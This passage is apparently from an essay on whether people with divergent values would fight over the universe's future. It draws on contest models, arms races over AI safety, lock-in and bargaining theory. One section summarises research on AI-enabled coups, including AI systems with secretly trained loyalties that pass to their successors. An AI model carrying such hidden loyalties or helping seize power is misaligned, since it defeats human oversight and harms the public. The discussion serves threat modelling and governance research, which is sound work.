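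Dan would also deny that he is meddling, because he doesn't accept that his neighbour can rightly own a mind. Rivals can't agree to leave each other's property alone until they agree on what counts as property. Dan's horror also exposes him to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Alice, who does not care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

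The economist Amartya Sen showed how meddling preferences cause problems even without threats. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he considered two modest rules. Under the first, the *Pareto principle*, society should rank one outcome above another if everybody prefers it. Under the second, at least two people should each have some personal matter on which their own preference decides the ranking. Sen proved that no way of ranking outcomes can follow both rules for every possible set of preferences without sometimes producing a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

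His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Each man has the right to choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. Each outcome therefore ranks below one of the others, so none is best.

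Dividing the universe gives each owner the final say over their own territory, so it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two communities each hold a galaxy, and each practises a rite that the other considers blasphemous. Each gets 1 unit of value from practising its own rite and 2 units if the other's stops, so they get 1 each if both practise their rites and 2 each if both stop. They could agree to stop, but each would then have to monitor what the other did in its own galaxy. If only one community objected this strongly, the other would have no reason to agree.

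Sen's theorem shows that respecting everyone's borders can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. It does not show that people with such preferences must fight, or that a division is worse for them than war. Sen concluded that liberty may ultimately depend less on the rules for combining preferences than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices.

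### When none of the powers shares your values

Suppose that Ben gets no share, but a hundred powers, none with exactly his values, divide the universe between them. Many people feel that he would still be better off than under a single ruler, and Carlsmith has tried to work out why. If each power optimises its own part, one might fill it with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumb tacks, which is no improvement for someone who wants none of them. If they bargain well, they might merge their goals into a compromise and pursue it as intensely as a dictator would. Carlsmith wonders whether rivals might keep one another from optimising to the extreme, but he can't think of a convincing example.

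One reply to Ben is that when there are many powers, each has a reason to behave in ways the others reward, and they are less likely to all overlook something important. This helps Ben only if they reward what he values. Powers that reward each other for keeping contracts could still fill their galaxies with bliss. People whose values almost nobody shares can live safely today, but they have legal rights and some property, so their example shows the value of having a small share, not of having none.

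Whether Ben gains from dividing the universe among many powers also depends on how his values scale with the share he loves. Suppose each power independently has a 1 per cent chance of building something he would love. With one ruler, he has a 1 per cent chance of loving the whole universe. With a hundred equal powers, he can expect to love 1 per cent of it, so he gains nothing if his values are linear. But the chance that at least one power builds something he loves is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If his values saturate quickly enough for a hundredth of the universe to satisfy him, he should much prefer the hundred powers. Someone who cannot bear any cruelty anywhere is worse off with a hundred powers. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being cruel, the chance that at least one is cruel is also about 63 per cent.

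Matthew Barnett objects to the more general worry that our own interests suffer whenever the world gains powerful beings who do not share our values. If people's values differ as much as Carlsmith's argument supposes, that worry would also apply to ordinary population growth, since every new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But Barnett doubts he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He applies the same reasoning to a world of 80 billion agents, 90 per cent of them AIs with human-level abilities, though he adds that such a world could go very badly if the AIs were warlike or united against humans.

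His explanation is that more people bring more invention, specialisation and trade. If the population grows tenfold and output grows thirtyfold, the average person's share falls to a tenth, but they have three times as much. For selfish reasons, Barnett would even prefer an America with the values of the 1950s and four times today's income per person to today's America. Another commenter objected that slower growth might bring people the same wealth over a very long future and leave those now alive with a larger share. Barnett answered that without rapid progress he would die before then.

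This is a good reply for someone who mainly wants a longer and richer life, because output can grow faster than population. But the number of reachable stars does not grow, so for Anna, who cares about how many stars she can fill with bliss, ten times as many equal claimants means a tenth of the stars.

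## When the winner takes all, and how hard rivals then fight

Anna can keep a tenth of the stars only if nobody is strong enough to take it from her. Premise 4 is that one side would get nearly everything, permanently. This is a claim about technology and power, and it could be true or false whatever people value. Once such a contest begins, though, values affect how much each side will spend and how much danger it will accept to win.

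### Four properties of a contest

A contest can be winner-takes-all, zero-sum, indivisible or irreversible without having the other three properties, though people who describe a race for advanced AI often use all four terms together.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | The winner gets nearly everything at issue | Two laboratories race to patent a vaccine. The loser gets no patent, but its staff benefit from the vaccine too, and the patent expires. |
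| Zero-sum | One side's gain is always the other's loss | Two farmers divide a fixed supply of water. Each gets some, and they can divide it differently next year. |
| Indivisible | Nobody can split the thing at issue | A couple who want to live together must choose one city. Both prefer either city to separating, and they can move later. |
| Irreversible | Nobody can undo the outcome | Two fleets fish a species to extinction. Each took half the catch, and both are worse off. |

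A contest over AI could be winner-takes-all without being zero-sum, since Anna and Ben would both lose if one of them rushed and built a machine that filled the universe with paperclips. If each rates their own future at 100, the other's at 90 and the paperclips at 0, each loses 10 points if the other wins and 100 if the universe fills with paperclips. They therefore have much more reason to prevent the accident than to beat each other. If each rates the other's future at 0, they have no shared interest in who wins, but both would still prefer an even chance of winning to the certainty of paperclips.

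### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition and dominate the world. Few leads are that large. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at first, the Soviet Union had an enormous army, and few Americans wanted another war.

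Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead of its rivals depends on how long a machine takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the usual gap between projects. If it takes a few days, a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. If it takes decades, several projects will probably stay close together.

The pattern of growth matters as much as its speed. Suppose a follower is always 180 days behind the leader. If both double their capability every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose growth keeps accelerating, so that each side's capability is 1 divided by the number of days it has left before reaching some limit. The leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower when the leader has 360 days left, 7 times when it has 30, and 181 times when it has one. If the leader's progress then stops, the follower catches up 180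 days later. Such a temporary lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to prevent the follower from catching up.

An advantage in AI may be difficult to use. A leader with better software still needs factories, robots and weapons, or some way to take over other people's. A rival with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines isn't helpless just because its AI is six months behind. The leader also has to be willing to act before anyone knows how large the advantage is.

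William MacAskill nevertheless expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all others if AI systems start improving themselves rapidly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that progress would then be faster than exponential, and that even a small lead could soon become decisive. But a coalition contains millions of people with different values, so somebody must also win the contest inside it before Anna's or Ben's values can take everything.

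### Why a victory might last

Past rulers could not permanently control the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes after death. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all these limits. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. It could also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

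Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could train a close imitation of himself and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who could design new citizens could make them sincere supporters of the regime, which would then need little surveillance.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology on the day it took power. It could secure ten years, use them to secure the next twenty, use those to secure forty more, and so on. Forethought calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Its success depends on whether the regime's chance of falling shrinks from one stage to the next. If that chance stayed at 10 per cent, the regime would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. If it started at 10 per cent and halved with each stage, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

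Lock-in can also preserve a division of power. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, many groups could each hold their own stars forever. The initial distribution of stars would then matter a great deal. Under a rule of finders keepers, it would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, which might be soon after a burst of AI progress. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take the sun's total energy output for minutes or hours.

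He doesn't claim that any of this is certain. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place in 2100. His mechanisms also depend on people being able to give an AI a goal that it keeps while it learns, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

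But people who only suspect that lock-in is possible still have a motive to attempt it. A democrat may think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist government in two hundred years, and a fascist may think the same about democracy. The liberal answer to that fear is to build institutions that stop any side from entrenching itself, but each side has to trust those institutions.

### How long leads have lasted

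The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the world for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, with a median lead of about seven weeks and a longest lead of 98 days.

These figures make leadership look less stable than it was, because a company often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. But Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, including some differences too small to be statistically reliable, so the top models were sometimes practically level.

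The gap between countries is longer. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lead in the example of accelerating growth was similar, and it hardly mattered a year before the limit but mattered a great deal a day before it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also fairly close behind. Between January and May 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average is six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when it scores strictly higher than an older closed model. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies sometimes don't release their best models.

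Skill at hacking may matter more than a general score to anyone who wants to disable a rival. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open models were six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. GLM-5.2 did relatively better on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks, which are closer to what a takeover would require.

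This evidence counts against the idea that one company is already pulling away from the rest. It is much weaker evidence about a period when AI systems do most of the research, because a company could then use its best model privately to build the next one. A seven-week lead is harmless if the leader can do little in that time that its rivals can't undo.

### Taking power from inside

A small group might not need to outpace any other country if it could take over the leading one. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems did these people's jobs, a leader could act without their consent.

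Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. An executive at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, and those systems might pass the loyalty on when they help to build their successors. A few people might also have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, persuade and hack. The three researchers recommend that companies and governments share access to AI more widely, audit systems for hidden loyalties, and build AI that refuses to help with a coup.

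These are possibilities, and there is no record of such coups to estimate their likelihood from. However, frequent changes of the leading model do not make an inside takeover much less likely. The plotters have to get ahead of their own colleagues and government, which they could do while their country was only weeks ahead of the next. The coup alone would give them only one country, and they would control most of the world's resources only if that country had, or later gained, a decisive advantage over the others.

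Such a winner might also have worse values than a rival picked at random. Forethought warns that people who become dictators may be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Both Anna and Ben could consider that outcome worse than an empty universe.

### Winning without a battle

One set of values might also gain control of almost everything very gradually. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race that both countries would rather end. Coordination could solve this problem, at least in principle, because nobody wants the outcome.

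The other problem arises when some values are better suited to winning. The *strategy-stealing assumption*, named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that no values have this advantage. Suppose Anna competes with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. She can gather resources exactly as it does, then use them to make bliss instead of paperclips, so her values put her at no disadvantage.

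Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. Anna would never do this, because she wants the galaxy for something. She also can't offer the locust a deal in which both slow down, because it doesn't care about waste.

A 1 per cent advantage could be enough. Suppose Anna sends out her ships a year before the locust does, but the locust's ships are 1 per cent faster. The locust arrives first at every place more than 101 years away at Anna's speed. If whoever arrives first keeps the territory, Anna gets a small region around her home and the locust gets nearly everything else.

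But nothing travels faster than light. If Anna's ships already go at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, no rival can be more than about 0.1 per cent faster, however much fuel it burns. A locust could still overtake her on a long enough journey, but only if it started close enough behind her and gained enough speed from the extra fuel. It could also try to conquer what Anna had settled. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20 per cent. Carlsmith is wary of anyone who feels confident about how wars between galaxies would go.

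He also describes more ordinary disadvantages. A competitor that is willing to lie, has no fragile human bodies to protect, or never stops to ask whether its methods are cruel may do better than one with scruples. Ben could lose to such a competitor by pausing to reflect. There would be no decisive battle, and the eventual winner might not be anyone alive today.

One remedy is to stop people from creating locusts, or to limit how fast anyone may expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, but enforcing such limits everywhere takes great power, which somebody could abuse. Trying to prevent the slow kind of victory could therefore bring about the sudden kind. Still, the threat of locusts gives Anna and Ben a reason to cooperate, since a locust would use Anna's galaxies for neither bliss nor varied lives.

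### How much rivals spend

Now suppose Anna and Ben are in a contest that one of them will win outright. In the standard economic model, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, each side chooses how much effort to put in, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If Anna puts in x and Ben puts in y, she wins with probability x/(x + y).

One more unit of effort raises Anna's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². She adds effort until that increase, multiplied by her stake V, equals one unit. If Ben has the same stake, they put in the same effort, so y = x and the increase is 1/(4x). Setting V/(4x) equal to 1 gives x = V/4. Each puts in effort equal to a quarter of the stake and still has an even chance of winning.

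The table gives the results when victory is worth 100 to each of them and they feel the same way about each other's victory.

| Value of the rival's victory | Stake | Each side spends | Expected result of the contest | Expected result of a free coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 95 |
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| −100 | 200 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

Victory is worth the same in every row, so spending rises only because each side dislikes the other's future more. In the last row, each side expects a worse result than if a machine had left the universe empty. If both spent only a tenth as much, each would still have an even chance of winning and would save 45, but either could then gain by spending a little more.

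In this model, the person with more fragile values has more to lose and so fights harder. In the example of pleasure and contact with reality, Anna stood to lose half of her best score and Ben all of his. If their stakes are 50 and 100, Anna's effort is about 11 and Ben's is about 22, so Ben wins two times out of three.

Spending also rises if effort determines the winner more reliably. Suppose Anna's chance of winning is xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ), where a larger m gives the bigger spender a greater advantage. For values of m up to 2, each side then spends mV/4. With a stake of 100, they spend 12.5 each when m is a half and 50 each when m is 2, which uses up everything they could expect to gain. A technology that made small leads decisive would be like a high m.

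Lock-in raises the stake because the winner keeps the prize for longer. Suppose holding power is worth 100 a decade and the rival's rule is worth nothing. If Anna and Ben compete again every decade, each spends 25 a decade, or 250 over a century. If the first contest settles the whole century, the stake is 1,000 and each spends 250 at once. The total is the same, but the loser of the single contest gets nothing for a hundred years, whereas with repeated contests each could expect to hold power for about half that time.

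### Prizes that people share and prizes they divide

How much the distance between people's values matters depends on what they are fighting over. If two groups fight over an oil field, the losers get no oil, whatever the winners believe. But if they fight over which religion the state will enforce, the losers care a great deal whether the winners' religion is almost the same as theirs or condemns them to death.

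The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray built this distinction into a model of conflict between groups, published in 2011. In their terms, oil money is a *private* prize, because a larger winning group has less for each member. A state religion is a *public* prize, because every member of the winning group enjoys all of it. They showed that, in a large population, the amount of conflict per person is roughly

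α[λP + (1 − λ)F].

Here α is how much people care about their group compared with themselves, and λ is the share of the prize that is public, from 0 to 1. F is *fractionalisation*, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. P is *polarisation*, which is a sum over all pairs of different groups, with each pair counted in both orders. Each term is the square of the first group's share of the population, times the second group's share, times the distance between what the two groups want.

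Suppose a population consists of two equal groups a distance d apart. Then F is 0.5 and P is 0.25d. With ten equal groups, each a distance d from the others, F rises to 0.9 but P falls to 0.09d. So splitting the population into more groups makes conflict over oil worse and conflict over religion milder. Doubling the distance between the groups doubles P and leaves F unchanged.

Esteban, Ray and Laura Mayoral tested the theory in 2012 on 138 countries between 1960 and 2008. They used the distance between groups' languages on the language family tree as a stand-in for cultural distance, and identified conflicts by counting battle deaths. With other factors held at their averages, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarisation raised the predicted chance of conflict from about 13 to about 29 per cent, and the same move in fractionalisation raised it from about 12 to about 25 per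 cent. Polarisation mattered more where control of the state brought mainly public prizes, such as power over political and religious life, and fractionalisation mattered more where there was oil to seize.

That is good evidence that wider differences between groups bring more conflict over public prizes, but it is indirect evidence for any claim about reflective values. None of the groups was fighting over how to use resources on the scale of a galaxy. Groups with distant languages may also have old grievances or live in regions of unequal wealth, and the study can't rule out every explanation of that sort.

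Anna and Ben's contest is mostly over a public prize, what fills the universe. Surprisingly, the theory therefore predicts little conflict if all humans are alien to one another on reflection. If eight billion people each wanted a different future and were equally far apart, polarisation would be almost zero. Each person would have little chance of winning and would put in little effort. Two large camps, each united around a single vision, would be much more dangerous. The model assumes that a group's strength comes from what its members contribute, so this conclusion no longer holds if technology lets one person do the fighting of millions.

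### Racing and safety

Rivals can sacrifice safety as well as effort to win. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

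A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is the *enmity* between teams, which is 0 when nobody minds who wins and 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore a stake measured on a scale where victory is worth 1. If Anna gives Ben's future 90 out of 100, for example, e is 0.1.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and Anna's is higher by 0.2. If Ben lets her win at safety level s, his expected payoff is s(1 − e). If he overtakes her by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.2, his expected payoff is about s − 0.2. He prefers to overtake if es is greater than 0.2, so Anna has to keep her safety level at or below 0.2/e to stay ahead. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for this lead and a smaller one.

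| Enmity | Value of the rival's safe victory, out of 100 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 95% |

These probabilities depend on invented units, but the pattern is important. The race is more dangerous when competitors dislike the prospect of a rival winning, and when the lead is narrow. Frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index suggest that the competitors are close, which makes it less likely that one of them can already overpower the rest but more tempting to skip a test.

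Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.3. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level averages 0.2, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to almost nothing. Adding teams also increases the danger.

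The model caps e at 1, though the argument about reflective values allows it to be higher. If Anna values Ben's victory at −100, e is 2, and she would prefer a disaster to his winning. She might then sabotage his safety work, which no team in the model can do.

Some omissions make the models too pessimistic. Spending on AI also produces medicines and other useful things, so it isn't all wasted. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that a team gains speed by neglecting safety, but a company whose systems keep failing may lose customers and have to stop work. Teams may also refuse to gamble with other people's lives even when the gamble would help them win. In all these models, the rivals can't agree to divide the prize, though they would often gain by doing so.

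Other omissions make the models too optimistic. Participants in laboratory contests usually spend more than Tullock's model predicts, apparently in part because they enjoy winning. In the models, rivals also know how much each would lose if the other won. In the race for AI, Anna has to guess how Ben would feel about her winning. Suppose she leads by 0.05 and believes his enmity is 1, when it is really 0.1 and he would be nearly as happy with her victory as with his own. She expects him to cut almost every precaution to overtake her, so she lowers her own safety level from 0.5 to 0.05. This raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 95 per cent.

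## Why rivals might fail to divide the prize

Anna cut her precautions because she expected Ben to do almost anything to overtake her. If they could agree in advance on how to divide the universe, neither would need to race. Premise 5 is that they would not make such an agreement, or would not keep it. Political scientists face a similar puzzle about why two sides go to war when war destroys lives, as well as wealth the two sides could have shared.

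*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that some peaceful division is nearly always better for both sides than fighting. Suppose Anna would win a war with probability 0.6, the war would cost each side a tenth of the prize's value, and both have linear values. Anna can expect 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, from fighting, and Ben can expect 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. Both therefore prefer peace if Anna's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. If Anna wins with probability p and the war costs her a and Ben b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

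These costs are measured as fractions of the prize, so if the prize becomes a hundred times more valuable and the war does the same damage, the range shrinks to between 0.599 and 0.601. A very small disagreement about who would win is then enough to prevent a deal. If both sides had saturating values, however, almost any border would be better for both than war.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational rivals might fight instead of making a deal. They may hide what they know about their strength or determination, they may have no way to commit to a deal, or they may be unable to divide the prize.

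### Hidden strength and hidden values

If Anna and Ben each expect to win with probability 0.8, each will demand at least 0.7 of the prize, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals with the same information would agree on the odds. If two rivals disagree, at least one of them has reasoned badly or knows something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by talking, but each has a motive to mislead the other.

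In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians, confident of their strength, made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan could not correct this misjudgment, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

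Rivals can also hide how much they care about the prize. Suppose Anna would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer losses worth 0.1 of the prize to her. As far as she knows, Ben's losses are equally likely to be worth 0.02 or 0.3 of the prize to him. The same losses are smaller relative to the prize for someone who cares more about it, so the low figure might describe a Ben who would find Anna's future worthless, and the high figure a Ben who would be fairly content with it. If Anna demands 0.62 of the prize, Ben will accept in either case. If she demands 0.9, he will accept only if his losses from war would be high, and otherwise they will fight. The larger demand gives her an average of 0.7, so she makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

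People who want a larger share have a reason to exaggerate how far apart their values are. Anna would offer Ben 0.38 of the prize instead of 0.1 if she thought he was the less contented type, so the more contented Ben would like her to think that. She therefore learns very little when Ben tells her that his values are linear and her victory would be a catastrophe.

However, hidden information is a poor explanation of long wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually knows a good deal about the other's strength and resolve. Learning more can even make war more likely. Britain made concessions in the late 1930s partly because it didn't know how much Hitler wanted, and its leaders became more willing to fight as this became clearer. If Anna and Ben reflected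 for years and confirmed that their values were opposed, they would remove one obstacle to a deal, but they might also lose hope that their values would converge and make a deal unnecessary.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

Fearon's second explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal good for both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose Ben would win a war today with probability 0.6, but Anna is about to make a breakthrough that will raise her chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.95. War would still reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

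If Ben attacks now, he can expect 0.5 of the prize. If he waits until after the breakthrough, he will get at most 0.15, because Anna could expect 0.85 from fighting and will refuse any smaller share. Anna would promise him a permanent share of 0.55 today, since the remaining 0.45 is better than the 0.3 she can expect from an immediate war. But they both know that she would gain by demanding more after the breakthrough. She could let him have everything until then, but if nearly all the prize lies in the distant future, this is worth too little to stop him from attacking.

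As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Ben can have this fear without thinking that Anna will ever attack him, and without either of them misunderstanding the other.

Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that the amount the rising side could secure by fighting is about to grow by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. In the example it grows by 0.55, and peace saves only 0.2. If Anna's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.5, she would later accept a share of 0.4, and Ben could hope for up to 0.6 without fighting. The danger therefore comes from large, rapid shifts in power, which accelerating progress in AI could produce.

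An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose Anna would win with probability 0.75 if she attacked first and 0.45 if Ben did. With costs of 0.1 each, Anna needs a share of at least 0.65 to leave Ben alone, and Ben needs at least 0.45 to leave her alone. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace by punishing whoever cheats, but a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone, and neither can the loser of a contest that ends in lock-in.

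The rising side can sometimes make a settlement easier by giving away part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to preserve the balance of power. Anna could share her breakthrough with Ben. But a concession can itself shift the balance. In 1939, Stalin seems to have wanted some tiny Finnish islands for the defence of Leningrad, but Finland refused to give them up, largely because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. Computers and energy could cause the same problem in a contest over AI, because whoever receives them in a settlement can use them to overturn it.

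Fearon doesn't claim that shifting power is usually enough to cause a war. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk a general war because they feared Russia's growing strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. So a commitment problem between Anna and Ben would make conflict more likely but not certain.

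### Prizes that nobody can divide

The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the throne of Spain. Only one man can be king, so the prize looks indivisible. Fearon grants that this could in principle make war rational, but he doubts that it often does. Rivals can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns, or draw lots, as some Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. In practice, though, custom and domestic politics usually rule out such arrangements.

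Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose Anna and Ben have threshold values and each need 60 per cent of the universe. If they fight, Anna wins with probability 0.6 and the war lowers each one's payoff by 0.1, so they can expect 0.5 and 0.3. A lottery with the same odds is better for both, because they can expect 0.6 and 0.4. But if Ben loses the draw, he has nothing, and he can still expect 0.3 from a war. The lottery therefore prevents a war only if something stops the loser from fighting afterwards.

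The universe can be divided whatever people's ultimate values are, since it contains an enormous number of separate stars. But those values can make a division useless to someone who needs more than half, or who can't bear a certain practice existing anywhere. A lottery could still help such people, but Powell's argument assumes they would be willing to take part. A believer might regard drawing lots for a holy place as a desecration, whatever the odds.

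### Sacred values

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied people who refuse to trade something they hold sacred. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however large, could justify giving up the land, Jerusalem, or the refugees' right to return to their former homes. These people, whom the paper calls *moral absolutists*, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

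Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the first version for settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The second added that the United States would pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

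When the deal included a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists became less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, while absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutists softened when the other side gave up something sacred of its own. Among the students, such a concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. It didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work, so it probably mattered as a loss or an acknowledgement by the other side rather than as a practical gain.

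This is a problem for Fearon's reasoning, because a side payment is a standard way to divide something that looks indivisible. If Ben regards contact with reality as sacred, offering him a thousand extra galaxies to abandon it in one could make him less willing to settle. But all the deals were hypothetical, and people can become more flexible when somebody describes the choice differently. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people express outrage at trading a sacred value for money, yet often accept the trade if it is presented as routine or as a tragic choice between two important things.

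A later survey is more encouraging. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) asked 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians in the spring of 2022 to rank possible peace deals. Each deal either changed or kept the current arrangement on each of eight matters, including settlements, holy sites, prisoners and water, which gives 256 combinations. Each person ranked eight deals and the status quo. From these rankings, they estimated that both populations preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. The estimates describe average preferences, and the method assumes that people will trade one matter against another, which absolutists say they won't do. A determined minority could therefore still fight to stop a deal that is acceptable to both publics. The survey also took place before the attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza,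 and Cavatorta and colleagues found that Israelis who had been exposed to violence were less open to compromise.

Holy places are the clearest case of a prize that cannot be divided because of what people believe about it. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner examines the rival Hindu and Muslim claims to a site at Ayodhya in India. The failure to settle those claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. On his page about holy places, he argues that such sites are valuable to both religious and political leaders but cannot be divided. He also describes successful compromises, in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979.

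Other scholars think disputants make a place indivisible by how they argue about it. Powell cites Stacie Goddard's view that indivisibility depends on how each side justifies its claim while bargaining. Breger (2021) suggests dividing control of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem by function, with separate arrangements for administration, access, prayer and security. He grants that many Jews and Arabs would rather hear that the place is theirs, but he sees that preference as a matter of emotion and power, not logic.

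None of these people had reflected under ideal conditions, and reflection might change which things they hold sacred or persuade them that refusing to bargain does not help those things. Anna, as a classical utilitarian, has no sacred values in this sense. She will trade anything for enough pleasure, so she is in one respect easier to bargain with than most of her neighbours.

### Trades between moral views

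If Anna and Ben bargain, they may be able to do better than cut the universe in half. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord described exchanges that each side considers an improvement by its own moral view. Suppose one person cares mainly about animals and another mainly about poverty. The person who cares about poverty could give up meat if the other gives part of her income to the poor, and both would then think the world a better place. Ord noted that, for such trades to work, each person has to trust that the other will do what they promised and wouldn't have done it anyway.

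Dividing galaxies between people with common-sense values and people who want the greatest total wellbeing is a moral trade. It works because one side cares where its resources are and the other doesn't. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse list other differences that would make trade worthwhile. Some groups may want rocky planets or beautiful regions of space. Others may want resources soon, to benefit people alive today.

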